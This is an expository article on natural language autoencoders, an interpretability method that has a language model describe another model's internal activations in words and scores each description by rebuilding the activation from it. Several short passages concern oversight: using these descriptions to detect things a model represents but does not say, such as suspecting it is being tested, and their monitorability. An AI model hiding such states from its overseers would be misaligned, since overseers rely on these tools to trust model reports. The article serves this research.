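# Round-trip reconstruction as a feedback signal for describing neural representations

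## Describing a vector in words, and checking the description

Round-trip reconstruction is a method for describing the internal states of a language model in ordinary words. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and finally converts the result into a choice of next word. A model called the verbalizer receives one of these lists and writes a short description of it. Another model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the list. The distance between the original and rebuilt lists gives a score, which training uses to improve the descriptions.

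The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside trained networks. The best-known version comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained verbalizers and reconstructors for several of the company's Claude models. They used them to look for things a model represented internally but did not state in its output, such as the possibility that it was being tested. Whether the descriptions are reliable enough for this depends on what a good reconstruction shows about the description it was made from.

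### What there is to describe

A model given the sentence "Maria left her umbrella on the train" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each word is one token. For every token the model keeps a vector, an ordered list of usually several thousand numbers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this vector starts as the token's embedding, a list the model has learned for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, a small network that works on one position at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token.

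From here on, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Before the first layer, the vector at "train" depends only on that word. Twenty layers later, attention may have added information from "Maria", "left" and "umbrella", so the vector may reflect that somebody has forgotten something, or that the sentence could end here. It cannot reflect anything after "train", because attention in these models does not use later tokens. The model under study is called the target model. It is frozen, which means researchers run text through it and copy its activations but never change its weights.

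Reading the sentence is not enough to describe the activation at "train" correctly. A reader might suggest "Someone has left an object on public transport; a full stop is likely", but the vector may hold different information from the sentence. By this layer it may have lost Maria's name, and it may contain something the sentence never states, such as a guess that the text is a language exercise. Annotators can't settle either point by labelling sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether an explanation of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

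### Probes, dictionaries and oracles

Earlier methods handle this difficulty by answering narrower questions or by relying on a person to supply what is missing. A linear probe answers one question chosen in advance. To test whether activations encode the presence of a vehicle, a researcher collects sentences with and without vehicles, extracts an activation *h* from each, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the first group and negative for the second. A simpler method uses averages. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a network of three neurons has the average state [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many texts about cats, and the line from zero to that point is the "cat" direction. Both methods need a person to provide the concept and the examples, so a probe for vehicles will not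 reveal the forgotten umbrella.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled examples. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe them as networks that reconstruct an activation through a sparse bottleneck. The reconstruction is *h* ≈ *b* + Σ *aᵢdᵢ*, where the *dᵢ* are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all of the coefficients *aᵢ* are zero. The dictionary entries are called latents. At "train", a latent for vehicles and one for lost property might be active, but training produces only numbered directions, without names. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that directions nobody could read would satisfy the training objective equally well. A person or another model names each latent afterwards by inspecting the texts on which it is most active and noting what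 they have in common. Much of the early enthusiasm was misplaced because these names could be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, a latent that researchers had taken to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection at all.

Activation oracles are language models trained to take activations and a plain-English question as input and to answer in sentences (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). In one demonstration, the target model had learned to play the game Taboo, leading a user to guess the word "tree" without writing it, and the oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training mixture consists of conversational questions and answers, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the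 tokens just before or after the activations. The source text supplies the answers for token prediction. For the other tasks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object, researchers can train only on cases where they can somehow obtain the truth about what the activation encodes, and they must trust the oracle to generalise from there. The user also has to think of the right question.

### Working backwards

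Translations can be checked without an answer key, and the same approach may work for descriptions of vectors. Suppose an English speaker has a letter translated into Hungarian, which she cannot read. She can ask a second translator, who has not seen the letter, to translate the Hungarian back into English, then compare the result with the original. If the two differ badly, something went wrong in translation. Researchers use the term "cycle consistency" for the requirement that a round trip return the original. Training on it requires only the letters, with no reference translations. However, it misses errors that cancel out. If the first translator replaces "niece" with the Hungarian word for "aunt", and the second translates that word back as "niece", the English matches the original but the Hungarian is still wrong.

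In interpretability, researchers first automated this kind of check for single neurons. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP block, and its activation is the single number it outputs for each token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages of text along with a neuron's activations on them and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real values. If the explanation is "vehicles that carry passengers", GPT-4 should predict a high value at "train" in the sentence about Maria and a value near zero at "umbrella". If the neuron actually fires on anything left behind, its real activation would be high at "umbrella", and the mismatch would show that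 the explanation is wrong.

OpenAI's post of the same title also reports that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. Researchers in 2023 were therefore already predicting activations from explanations and using the mismatch to improve the explanations. Of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, though, only a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored 0.8 or better, or about one in three hundred. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 still did worse than human explainers.

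OpenAI warned that a high-scoring explanation might capture only a correlation and fail on unfamiliar text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly. It checked whether a neuron fires on all the strings that refer to the stated concept and on no others, and whether the neuron causally affects how the network handles that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations showed high error rates and little causal effect.

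In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the OpenAI project and has since moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons are far easier to interpret than the field had come to believe. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he interpreted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is around 90%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is good but notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

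In Goodfire's 10 November paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier. The judge could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Where a neuron fired strongly, the judge could simulate its token-by-token behaviour well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from deleting it. Weaker activations appear to matter little to the model's predictions, since switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9%. Explaining a neuron and simulating it from the explanation mostly failed in 2023 but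 now works fairly well.

### From one unit to a whole vector

A description of a neuron predicts a single number for each text, so we can test it on any new text. A description of the activation at "train" covers several thousand numbers at one point in one sentence, so we can't test it on other texts. The only way to run the same kind of test is to reconstruct those numbers from the description.

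One could try to do this with labelled units. An SAE rebuilds an activation from its latents, so if a language model could predict how active each latent is from its label, the predictions could replace the coefficients that the SAE computes. EleutherAI tried this on Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 50 of which are active at any token. Given a latent's label and a 32-token passage, Llama 3.1 8B predicted whether the latent was active at the end of the passage.

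Llama found 34% of the active latents when the labels came from each latent's strongest examples, and 42% when they came from examples across its whole range. Telling the model how well each label had scored in earlier tests raised this to 58%. The false alarms did more harm. Llama rejected about 90% of the inactive latents, but with 131,000 latents in total, that left some 13,000 wrongly switched on, compared with 50 that should have been on. EleutherAI estimated that the method would need to reject at least 99.9%. Even for latents known to be active, the predicted strength had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true one. When the group replaced the SAE's encoder completely, the target model's performance nearly collapsed.

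Better labels of the kind Goodfire now produces would improve these figures, but they probably wouldn't eliminate the accumulated error. When a vector is assembled from separately described units, every unit in the dictionary adds a small error. Describing the whole vector at once avoids this problem, but then something other than a dictionary must turn the description into numbers.

Work on the privacy of search databases shows that a loop over whole vectors can succeed. Such databases store a text embedding for each document, a single vector that summarises the whole passage (unlike the token embeddings above). Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked whether someone who holds only the embedding *e* can recover the passage. If *φ* is the network that makes embeddings, the task is to find the text *x* whose embedding points most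 nearly the same way as *e*:

*x̂* = arg max cos(*φ*(*x*), *e*)

Nobody can try every possible text, so Vec2Text starts with a guess and corrects it. A first model writes the guess from the target embedding *e*. The system embeds the guess with the embedding model *φ*, and a correction model writes a better guess using the text of the current one, its embedding, *e*, and the difference between the two embeddings. The system repeats the embedding and correction with each new guess. It only needs to be able to query *φ*, without access to its inner workings.

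The system's first guess was never exactly right on 32-token passages from Wikipedia. After 50 rounds of correction, it recovered 40.6% of them word for word, and when it also kept several candidate texts at each round, it recovered 92%. Longer passages were harder, and with an OpenAI embedding model and passages averaging 81 tokens, the same procedure recovered 8% exactly. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies the approach to current commercial embedding models.

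A recovered text can contain errors, such as a wrong name, and still have almost the same embedding as the original. In these experiments, where a cosine of 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction, the runs that recovered 40.6%, 92% and 8% of passages exactly all ended with an average cosine of 0.99. On clinical notes the average was 0.98, yet only 26% of the notes were recovered exactly, and in one example a patient called Arntson became Arpson. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports that a correction model trained on the errors of one embedding network also brought the recovered texts closer to the originals in wording for three other networks, while the cosine similarity fell. The similarity probably fell because the correction model was not given the target embedding, but the result shows that a text can become more accurate while its embedding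 moves further from the target.

Morris and colleagues could notice such errors because they had the original passages. They also checked the guesses with a fixed network, which could not adapt to the model that wrote them. Neither safeguard is available for the activation at "train". No passage counts as the right answer, and no existing network turns descriptions of activations into activations, so somebody has to train one.

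### The bare loop

The idea predates the existing systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with independently proposing a similar architecture in 2023, which the two called a Consistency Lens. Roger later advised the Anthropic project in its early stages. While that project was under way, Chalnev independently developed much the same design under the name Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles.

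Stripped of its training procedure, the design has four parts. The target model reads "Maria left her umbrella on the train", and a researcher copies out the activation *h* at the last word. The verbalizer receives *h*, without the sentence, and writes a text *z*, perhaps "a traveller has forgotten something; the sentence is about to end". The reconstructor receives *z*, without the sentence and without *h*, and produces a vector *ĥ* of the same length. The error is the squared distance between the two vectors:

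*h* → *z* → *ĥ*, error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues average this quantity over a large collection of activations and train both models to make the average small. Together, the two models form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). No one has to label an activation or think of a question to ask about it. People still choose the text the target model reads, the layer the activations come from, and the kind of description the two models start with.

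## How the round trip is trained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write the average error that training minimises as

*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor and the description *z* comes from the verbalizer, AV. The E stands for an average over many activations and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. All the activations come from one layer *l*, somewhere between the middle and the end of the target model, and the researchers rescale each one to length 1. The activation (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This keeps training stable, but it also means that the loss concerns only the direction of an activation. A description earns nothing for conveying how long the vector was.

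A loss of 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing how much activations differ from one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that always returns the mean. Such a reconstructor has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1.

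Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss requires *z* to be readable or related to what *h* contains. To keep the descriptions in intelligible English, they rely on how the two models are initialized and on a penalty during training.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The verbalizer is a language model with the same architecture and initial weights as the target model. The researchers prompt it to act as an AI researcher and describe the content of a vector in four or five snippets of text. They replace the embedding of one special token in the prompt with the activation, so the first layer receives the vector for "train" from the sentence about Maria's umbrella as if it were a word's embedding. The verbalizer writes its description at temperature 1, drawing each token at random with the probabilities it has computed, so two runs on the same activation usually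 produce different descriptions.

In the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply the unit-length activation by a constant α before inserting it, which makes it much longer than a typical token embedding. They suspect, without having studied it carefully, that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers nearly unchanged and so reaches the layers whose weights can interpret it. To choose α, they compared two training runs at each candidate value, one with the correct descriptions and one with randomised ones. They picked the value with the largest gap in final loss, because a small gap would mean that the verbalizer was getting little information from the vector.

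The rule of thumb from these trials is to set α at about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a small NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and used a length of 1,000 for activations that average about 900. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now weakly recommend replacing the constant with a learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant vector), which improved results slightly in informal experiments.

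The reconstructor also starts as a copy of the target model, but it keeps only the first *l* layers because it produces a layer-*l* vector. It is therefore considerably smaller than the verbalizer. kitft's *NLA Models*, the Hugging Face collection of the released pairs, lists a 27-billion-parameter verbalizer and a 19-billion-parameter reconstructor for Gemma-3-27B, and a 71-billion-parameter verbalizer and a 47-billion-parameter reconstructor for Llama-3.3-70B.

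A fixed prompt presents the description as a text to summarise. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the last token of the prompt can combine information from the whole description. The reconstructor takes the layer-*l* vector *a* at that token and returns *ĥ* = *Wa* + *b*, where training sets the matrix *W* and the vector *b*. Šekrst and Geld point out that this extra map matters because *a* is the state of a network that has just processed a prompt containing a description, which differs from the state of a network that has reached "train" in a sentence about Maria.

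### The warm start

The training loop cannot start from plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never received a layer-*l* activation in place of a word, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it produces nonsense when given one. Some early runs that skipped the warm start ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose.

Both models first learn from examples. The researchers cut documents off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text but not the activation, and asked which four or five features a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. One passage describes arrests at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off after "Jos" in "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's answer included the need to complete the dynasty's name, the narrative's move to a cabinet meeting the next day, and the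 formal chronicle style.

For each answer *s*, the verbalizer learns to write *s* from *h*, and the reconstructor learns to predict *h* from *s*. After this stage the FVE is typically between 0.3 and 0.4, so Claude's guesses already contain a fair amount of information about the activations.

Claude's descriptions are still guesses, because Claude sees only the text and has to imagine what another model is doing with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt suggests answers to Claude and introduces biases they cannot identify. As a partial remedy, they use mostly ordinary documents for the warm start, since a model that is continuing a document has no assistant persona for Claude to speculate about. They did not study how well this works.

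After later training, the finished verbalizers still write short paragraphs with topic headings, a habit of Claude's that they picked up at this stage. The loss also does not reliably correct for poor starting texts. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which NLAs with different starting texts reconstructed about equally well, although their descriptions differed in plausibility.

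### Joint training

From here on, training needs only activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeatedly draw a batch of activations, have the verbalizer write a group of descriptions for each activation, and update both models on the results. Lek and colleagues, who repeated the method on three open models, took ten activations from each web document. They used a quarter of the documents for the verbalizer's warm start, another quarter for the reconstructor's, and half for joint training.

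The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Its input is a description and its target is the true activation, so differentiating the squared error gives the change in each weight that would reduce it.

The reconstructor's error can't be backpropagated to the verbalizer's weights, because the reconstructor reads sampled words and sampling isn't differentiable. A slight change in the weights may raise the probability of "umbrella" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the sampled text still contains either "umbrella" or some other word. Chalnev tried using a smooth approximation to the sampled words so that the error could be backpropagated through them, but had not got it to work.

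What one can differentiate is the probability of each description. The gradient of the loss with respect to the verbalizer's weights is

∇*L* = E[ ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² · ∇ log AV(*z* | *h*) ]

where AV(*z* | *h*) is the probability that the verbalizer writes *z* when given *h*. This is a reinforcement learning problem. The verbalizer tries out descriptions, receives the negative of the error as a reward, and comes to write the better ones more often. Taken literally, though, the formula lowers the probability of every description it samples, since no error is negative, and only lowers the bad ones by more. That is a noisy way to learn.

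For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares descriptions of the same activation with one another. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, sets out the calculation. If the descriptions in a group have rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, each one receives an advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

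The update makes every token of a description more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. It stops rewarding further change once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, which limits how much one batch can change the model.

Here is a group of four for the activation at "train" in Maria's sentence, with invented texts and figures. For vectors of length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between them, so a cosine of 0.8 gives an error of 0.4 and a reward of −0.4.

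| Sampled description | Cosine | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody on a journey has forgotten something; the sentence may end here | 0.80 | −0.40 | +0.45 |
| A sentence about public transport | 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| A woman has left her umbrella on a bus; a full stop is likely | 0.85 | −0.30 | +1.34 |
| Instructions for repairing a train | 0.70 | −0.60 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is −0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.112, which gives the advantages in the last column. The third description has the highest reward, so the update makes all of it more likely, including the incorrect word "bus". GRPO applies one advantage to the whole description, so it can't credit "umbrella" while penalising "bus". The mistake will disappear only if other samples have "train" in the same place and score noticeably better for it. Chalnev has suggested using the reconstructor to work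 out how much each token contributed, which might make learning more efficient.

The advantages depend only on how the errors compare within the group. If the four errors had been 0.400, 0.401, 0.399 and 0.402, the advantages would not have changed, so a tiny difference in reconstruction error can influence the verbalizer as much as a large one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two changes to this scheme. The first is to use −log‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖ as the reward. They added the logarithm after experiments on Gemma-3-27B, where a few activations are much longer than the rest and produced enormous errors. The logarithm compressed those errors, but it is no longer needed for this because they now rescale all activations to length 1. It still changes the advantages, which in the example above become about +0.33, −0.53, +1.44 and −1.24, so the best description is rewarded more and the worst is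 penalized less. In informal experiments, training without the logarithm converged more slowly, but the descriptions were substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE. The researchers think dropping the logarithm may be an improvement.

The second change is the KL penalty, β · D(AV ‖ AV₀), where AV₀ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[AV(*z* | *h*) / AV₀(*z* | *h*)] over the descriptions that the current verbalizer writes. Suppose the verbalizer now gives a word a probability of 0.5 where AV₀ gave it 0.1. Each use of that word then adds log 5, or about 1.6, to the divergence and lowers the reward by the constant β times that amount. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the penalty keeps the descriptions fluent. Šekrst and Geld say its purpose is to prevent text that the reconstructor can exploit and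 a human reader cannot understand.

The penalty does not directly depend on whether the verbalizer's text is true. If "bus" and "train" were about equally likely after the warm start, the verbalizer can write either one with almost no penalty.

Unlike the fixed network in Vec2Text, the reconstructor learns at the same time as the verbalizer. Each step's reward is computed with the reconstructor fixed, but over many steps the reconstructor adapts to how the verbalizer writes. Lek and colleagues measured this in a variant of the method that uses a denoising reward. Over the first 200 updates, the reconstructor's score rose by 38.8 units on descriptions from the verbalizer at update 200, but by only 5.7 on descriptions from the warm-started verbalizer, so most of what it learned was specific to the new descriptions. A frozen reconstructor, which cannot adapt, also scored the later descriptions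 higher (0.466 versus 0.332), so at least part of the improvement must be in the text itself.

### How far training gets, and what it costs

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate reach an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. If going from 100 to 200 steps adds 0.05, going from 200 to 400 adds about another 0.05.

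On Gemma-3-27B, joint training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each. That is a little under 600 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. A well-funded academic group could afford this, but the researchers warn that the full procedure could be prohibitively expensive for the largest models because it trains two full language models with reinforcement learning.

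Other groups have obtained similar figures. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports a run on a newer model about the same size as Gemma, with eight descriptions per activation. Lek and colleagues used the hyperparameters from Anthropic's released code but generated the warm-start text with an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Trained by | Target model | FVE | Joint training |
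|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 0.38, rising to 0.71 | 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs |
| ceselder | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53, rising to about 0.78 | 800 steps |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50, rising to 0.63 | one pass over about 400,000 positions |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | about 0.75 at the end | up to 1,600 updates on 8 GH200 GPUs |

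An NLA's FVE also depends on the text that the activations come from. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the model card of a released verbalizer, reports 0.752 on the mixture of web pages and chats used in training. Vitenko's small NLA, whose joint training also used web pages and chats, scored 0.655 on new web text and 0.604 on new chats, but only 0.304 at 456 positions in the reasoning that Qwen3-1.7B writes before answering a problem. A researcher using an NLA to study a model's reasoning would therefore have much poorer reconstructions than the FVE on web pages and chats suggests.

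Comparing an FVE with a cosine is harder still, because the FVE also depends on the variance of the activations, which differs between models and layers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) write the reward as −2(1 − cos), so the error can be calculated from the cosine alone. The FVE is one minus that error divided by the variance. Suppose again that the average cosine is 0.8, which makes the error 0.4. The FVE is then 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 if the variance is 0.8, but 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2 if the variance is 0.5.

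Activations in the same layer tend to share a common direction, so a reconstructor can get a fairly high cosine without using the description at all. For vectors of length 1 with mean *h̄*, the variance is 1 − ‖*h̄*‖², and always guessing the direction of the mean gives an average cosine of ‖*h̄*‖. With a variance of 0.5, this guess gives a cosine of 0.71, so a reconstructor that reaches 0.8 has gained little from the description. With a variance of 0.8, the same guess gives only 0.45.

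Even two FVE values may not be comparable. Blasi Núñez and colleagues take the variance from the original model's activations on neutral prompts and keep it fixed when they test finetuned versions of the model. Because another definition is also in use, the model card *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* specifies that its figures use the raw-variance definition, which it calls conservative. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead uses a centred cosine, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect reconstruction is 1.

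Using a finished NLA also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduce the computation by averaging the activations over a window of neighbouring positions and describing the average. They trained an NLA for this using windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions in a quarter of the training examples and single positions in the rest. Averaging suits information that persists over a whole passage, but it dilutes information that appears at only one token.

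An NLA sometimes still works on a new version of its target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs transfer well between finetuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the four released pairs on lightly finetuned models, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest pair.

### Chalnev's version and other designs

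Chalnev's cycle-consistent activation oracles use the same loop at a smaller scale. The target model is Qwen3-8B, and the activations come from its middle layer. Both the verbalizer (which Chalnev calls the decoder) and the reconstructor (the encoder) are LoRA adapters. LoRA keeps a model's original weight matrices fixed and trains a correction to each one. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to learn. Chalnev's verbalizer adds the activation to its internal state at layer 1, whereas Anthropic's takes it in place of a token embedding. The reconstructor scores every token of the description and returns a weighted average of their middle-layer vectors, so it does not have to gather all the information at the last token.

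The two recipes differ more in their warm start. According to Lek and colleagues, Chalnev trained the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations and on predicting the surrounding tokens, while Anthropic's recipe trains both models on descriptions written by a teacher model. Chalnev used about 50,000 examples for the warm start, then trained the models jointly for 4,000 steps of GRPO, with four descriptions per activation, each up to 128 tokens. This reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

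Chalnev uses the cosine itself as the reward, which for GRPO is equivalent to a reward based on the squared error. The cosine equals 1 minus half the squared error, and GRPO removes both the 1 and the half when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. In the example above, cosines of 0.80, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.70 give the same four advantages as the squared errors do. Chalnev's reward differs in effect from Anthropic's only because Anthropic's uses a logarithm.

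The KL penalties differ more. Anthropic penalizes divergence from the warm-started verbalizer, while Chalnev penalizes divergence from the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which is given the description so far but neither the activation nor the prompt. A word that is predictable only from the activation therefore incurs a large penalty in Chalnev's setup, even when the warm-started verbalizer would have written it.

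A cosine of 0.8 can't be ranked directly against Anthropic's FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, but it does put an upper limit on the FVE. The variance of vectors of length 1 cannot exceed 1, so an average squared error of 0.4 means an FVE of at most 0.6, and less if the activations share a common direction. An FVE of 0.7 under this definition implies an average cosine of at least 0.85. Relative to the variation in the activations, Chalnev's reconstructions are therefore probably somewhat worse than those of the better NLAs. This is not evidence about which recipe is better, because the models, layers and description lengths differ.

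Chalnev's descriptions often read like guesses at the surrounding text. In a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description of the activation at "She" mentions Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev expects the loop to reinforce whatever kind of text the verbalizer starts with. If its early descriptions are guesses at the source text, the reconstructor learns to work from such guesses, and training then rewards the verbalizer for making more of them. Anthropic's verbalizers have kept Claude's paragraph style, which fits this expectation.

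In both designs, the verbalizer describes exactly the vector that the reconstructor must rebuild. Bazzani and Mossing instead give the verbalizer more information than the reconstructor must rebuild. Their baseline on Qwen3-8B follows Anthropic's recipe at layer 24, with 500 iterations of GRPO and eight descriptions per activation. They then gave the verbalizer the activations from all layers from 8 to 35 at the same position and, in a further version, a learned summary of earlier positions too. The reconstructor still had to rebuild only the layer-24 activation, because adding more layers to the target brought no benefit. The verbalizer can therefore use information that layer 24 lacks, but Bazzani and Mossing recognise that the reward may not encourage it to report that information unless doing so helps to rebuild the layer-24 activation.

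### Using the error on a finished description

All these systems use the reconstruction error to train the verbalizer. After training, a reader can sample one description of an activation without running the reconstructor. But the error can still be computed for any description, so a reader could also sample eight and keep the one with the lowest error, or revise a single description over many rounds, as Vec2Text does with its guesses. It is unclear whether anyone has tested if either procedure gives better descriptions of activations. *Why wouldn’t the analytical optimum of Natural Language Autoencoders just be regurgitating the context?* proposes training the verbalizer on the best of several samples instead of using GRPO, but this is only an idea, and it would still use the error for training.

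Existing tools measure the reconstruction error of finished descriptions but don't use it to change them. *NLA v3*, a public demonstration for Qwen2.5-7B, shows how much of an activation the reconstructor recovers from the first line of a description, from the first two lines, and so on. Its developers cut descriptions off at random lengths during training so that the verbalizer would put the most useful lines first. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* scores each claim in a description by reversing it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

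Keeping the best of eight samples would lower the error by construction, but results in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) make it doubtful that this would also remove false claims. The paper compared true accounts of activations with fluent alternatives in which one claim was false. Changing the claim moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the true activation, whereas substituting the account of a different activation moved it 23.86 degrees further. With an initial cosine of 0.8, the false claim would raise the squared error from 0.400 to about 0.401, and the wrong account would raise it to about 1.02. Selection by error would therefore easily reject a description of a different sentence, but would be a poor way to choose between an account that says Maria left her umbrella on a train and one that says she left it on a bus.

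## Three views of what a good reconstruction shows

A false claim in a description can leave the reconstruction almost unchanged, and researchers disagree about what this means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the descriptions are still informative, and they treat false claims as noise that a careful reader can filter out. Šekrst and Geld think reconstruction is the wrong test of whether a description is true. Lek and colleagues think reconstruction can still teach a verbalizer to write better descriptions if the reward changes.

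Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a description to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* separates claims about the input, the hidden state and the model's processing. "The text mentions an umbrella" is about the input, and anyone with the text can check it. "This vector still carries Maria's name" is about the hidden state, and "the model is planning to end the sentence" is about its processing. Checking either of these last two kinds of claim requires a way of reading the model that doesn't depend on the description.

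Lek and colleagues count false claims about the input. Šekrst and Geld call a description faithful only if it correctly identifies the role a state plays in producing the output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also uses the word "faithfulness", but applies it to single claims and explicitly excludes whether a description captures the model's later computation. A verbalizer could therefore make no mistakes about the input and still be unfaithful in Šekrst and Geld's sense.

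### What a small error guarantees

Anthropic counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Its reasoning is that the reconstructor has only the description to work from, so the FVE can rise above 0 only if the descriptions carry information about the activations.

In information theory, the mutual information *I*(*H*; *Z*) is the average amount by which reading the text *Z* reduces uncertainty about the vector *H*. It is zero if the two are independent, and two bits if the text always reveals which of four equally likely vectors was present. Calculating it directly requires *p*(*h* | *z*), the true distribution of activations given a description, which nobody knows.

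Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive a way around the problem that goes back to Barber and Agakov. Replace the unknown distribution with any model of it, *q*(*h* | *z*), and write

*I*(*H*; *Z*) = Ent(*H*) + E[log *q*(*h* | *z*)] + E[D(*p*(*h* | *z*) ‖ *q*(*h* | *z*))]

Ent(*H*) is the entropy of the activations, their total uncertainty before anybody reads a description. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model. It is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

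*I*(*H*; *Z*) ≥ Ent(*H*) + E[log *q*(*h* | *z*)]

The reconstructor supplies the model *q*. Suppose it treats the activation as Gaussian, centred on its prediction *ĥ* and with the same fixed variance σ² in every direction. Then

log *q*(*h* | *z*) = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / 2σ² + constant

and every reduction of 0.1 in the average squared error raises the bound by 0.05/σ². *High- and Low-level image component decomposition using VAEs for improved reconstruction* (2019) makes the same substitution for image autoencoders. Strictly, an ordinary Gaussian doesn't suit vectors of length 1, which all lie on a sphere. Lek and colleagues use a distribution on the sphere instead, and its log-likelihood is again the negative squared error, up to a scale and a constant.

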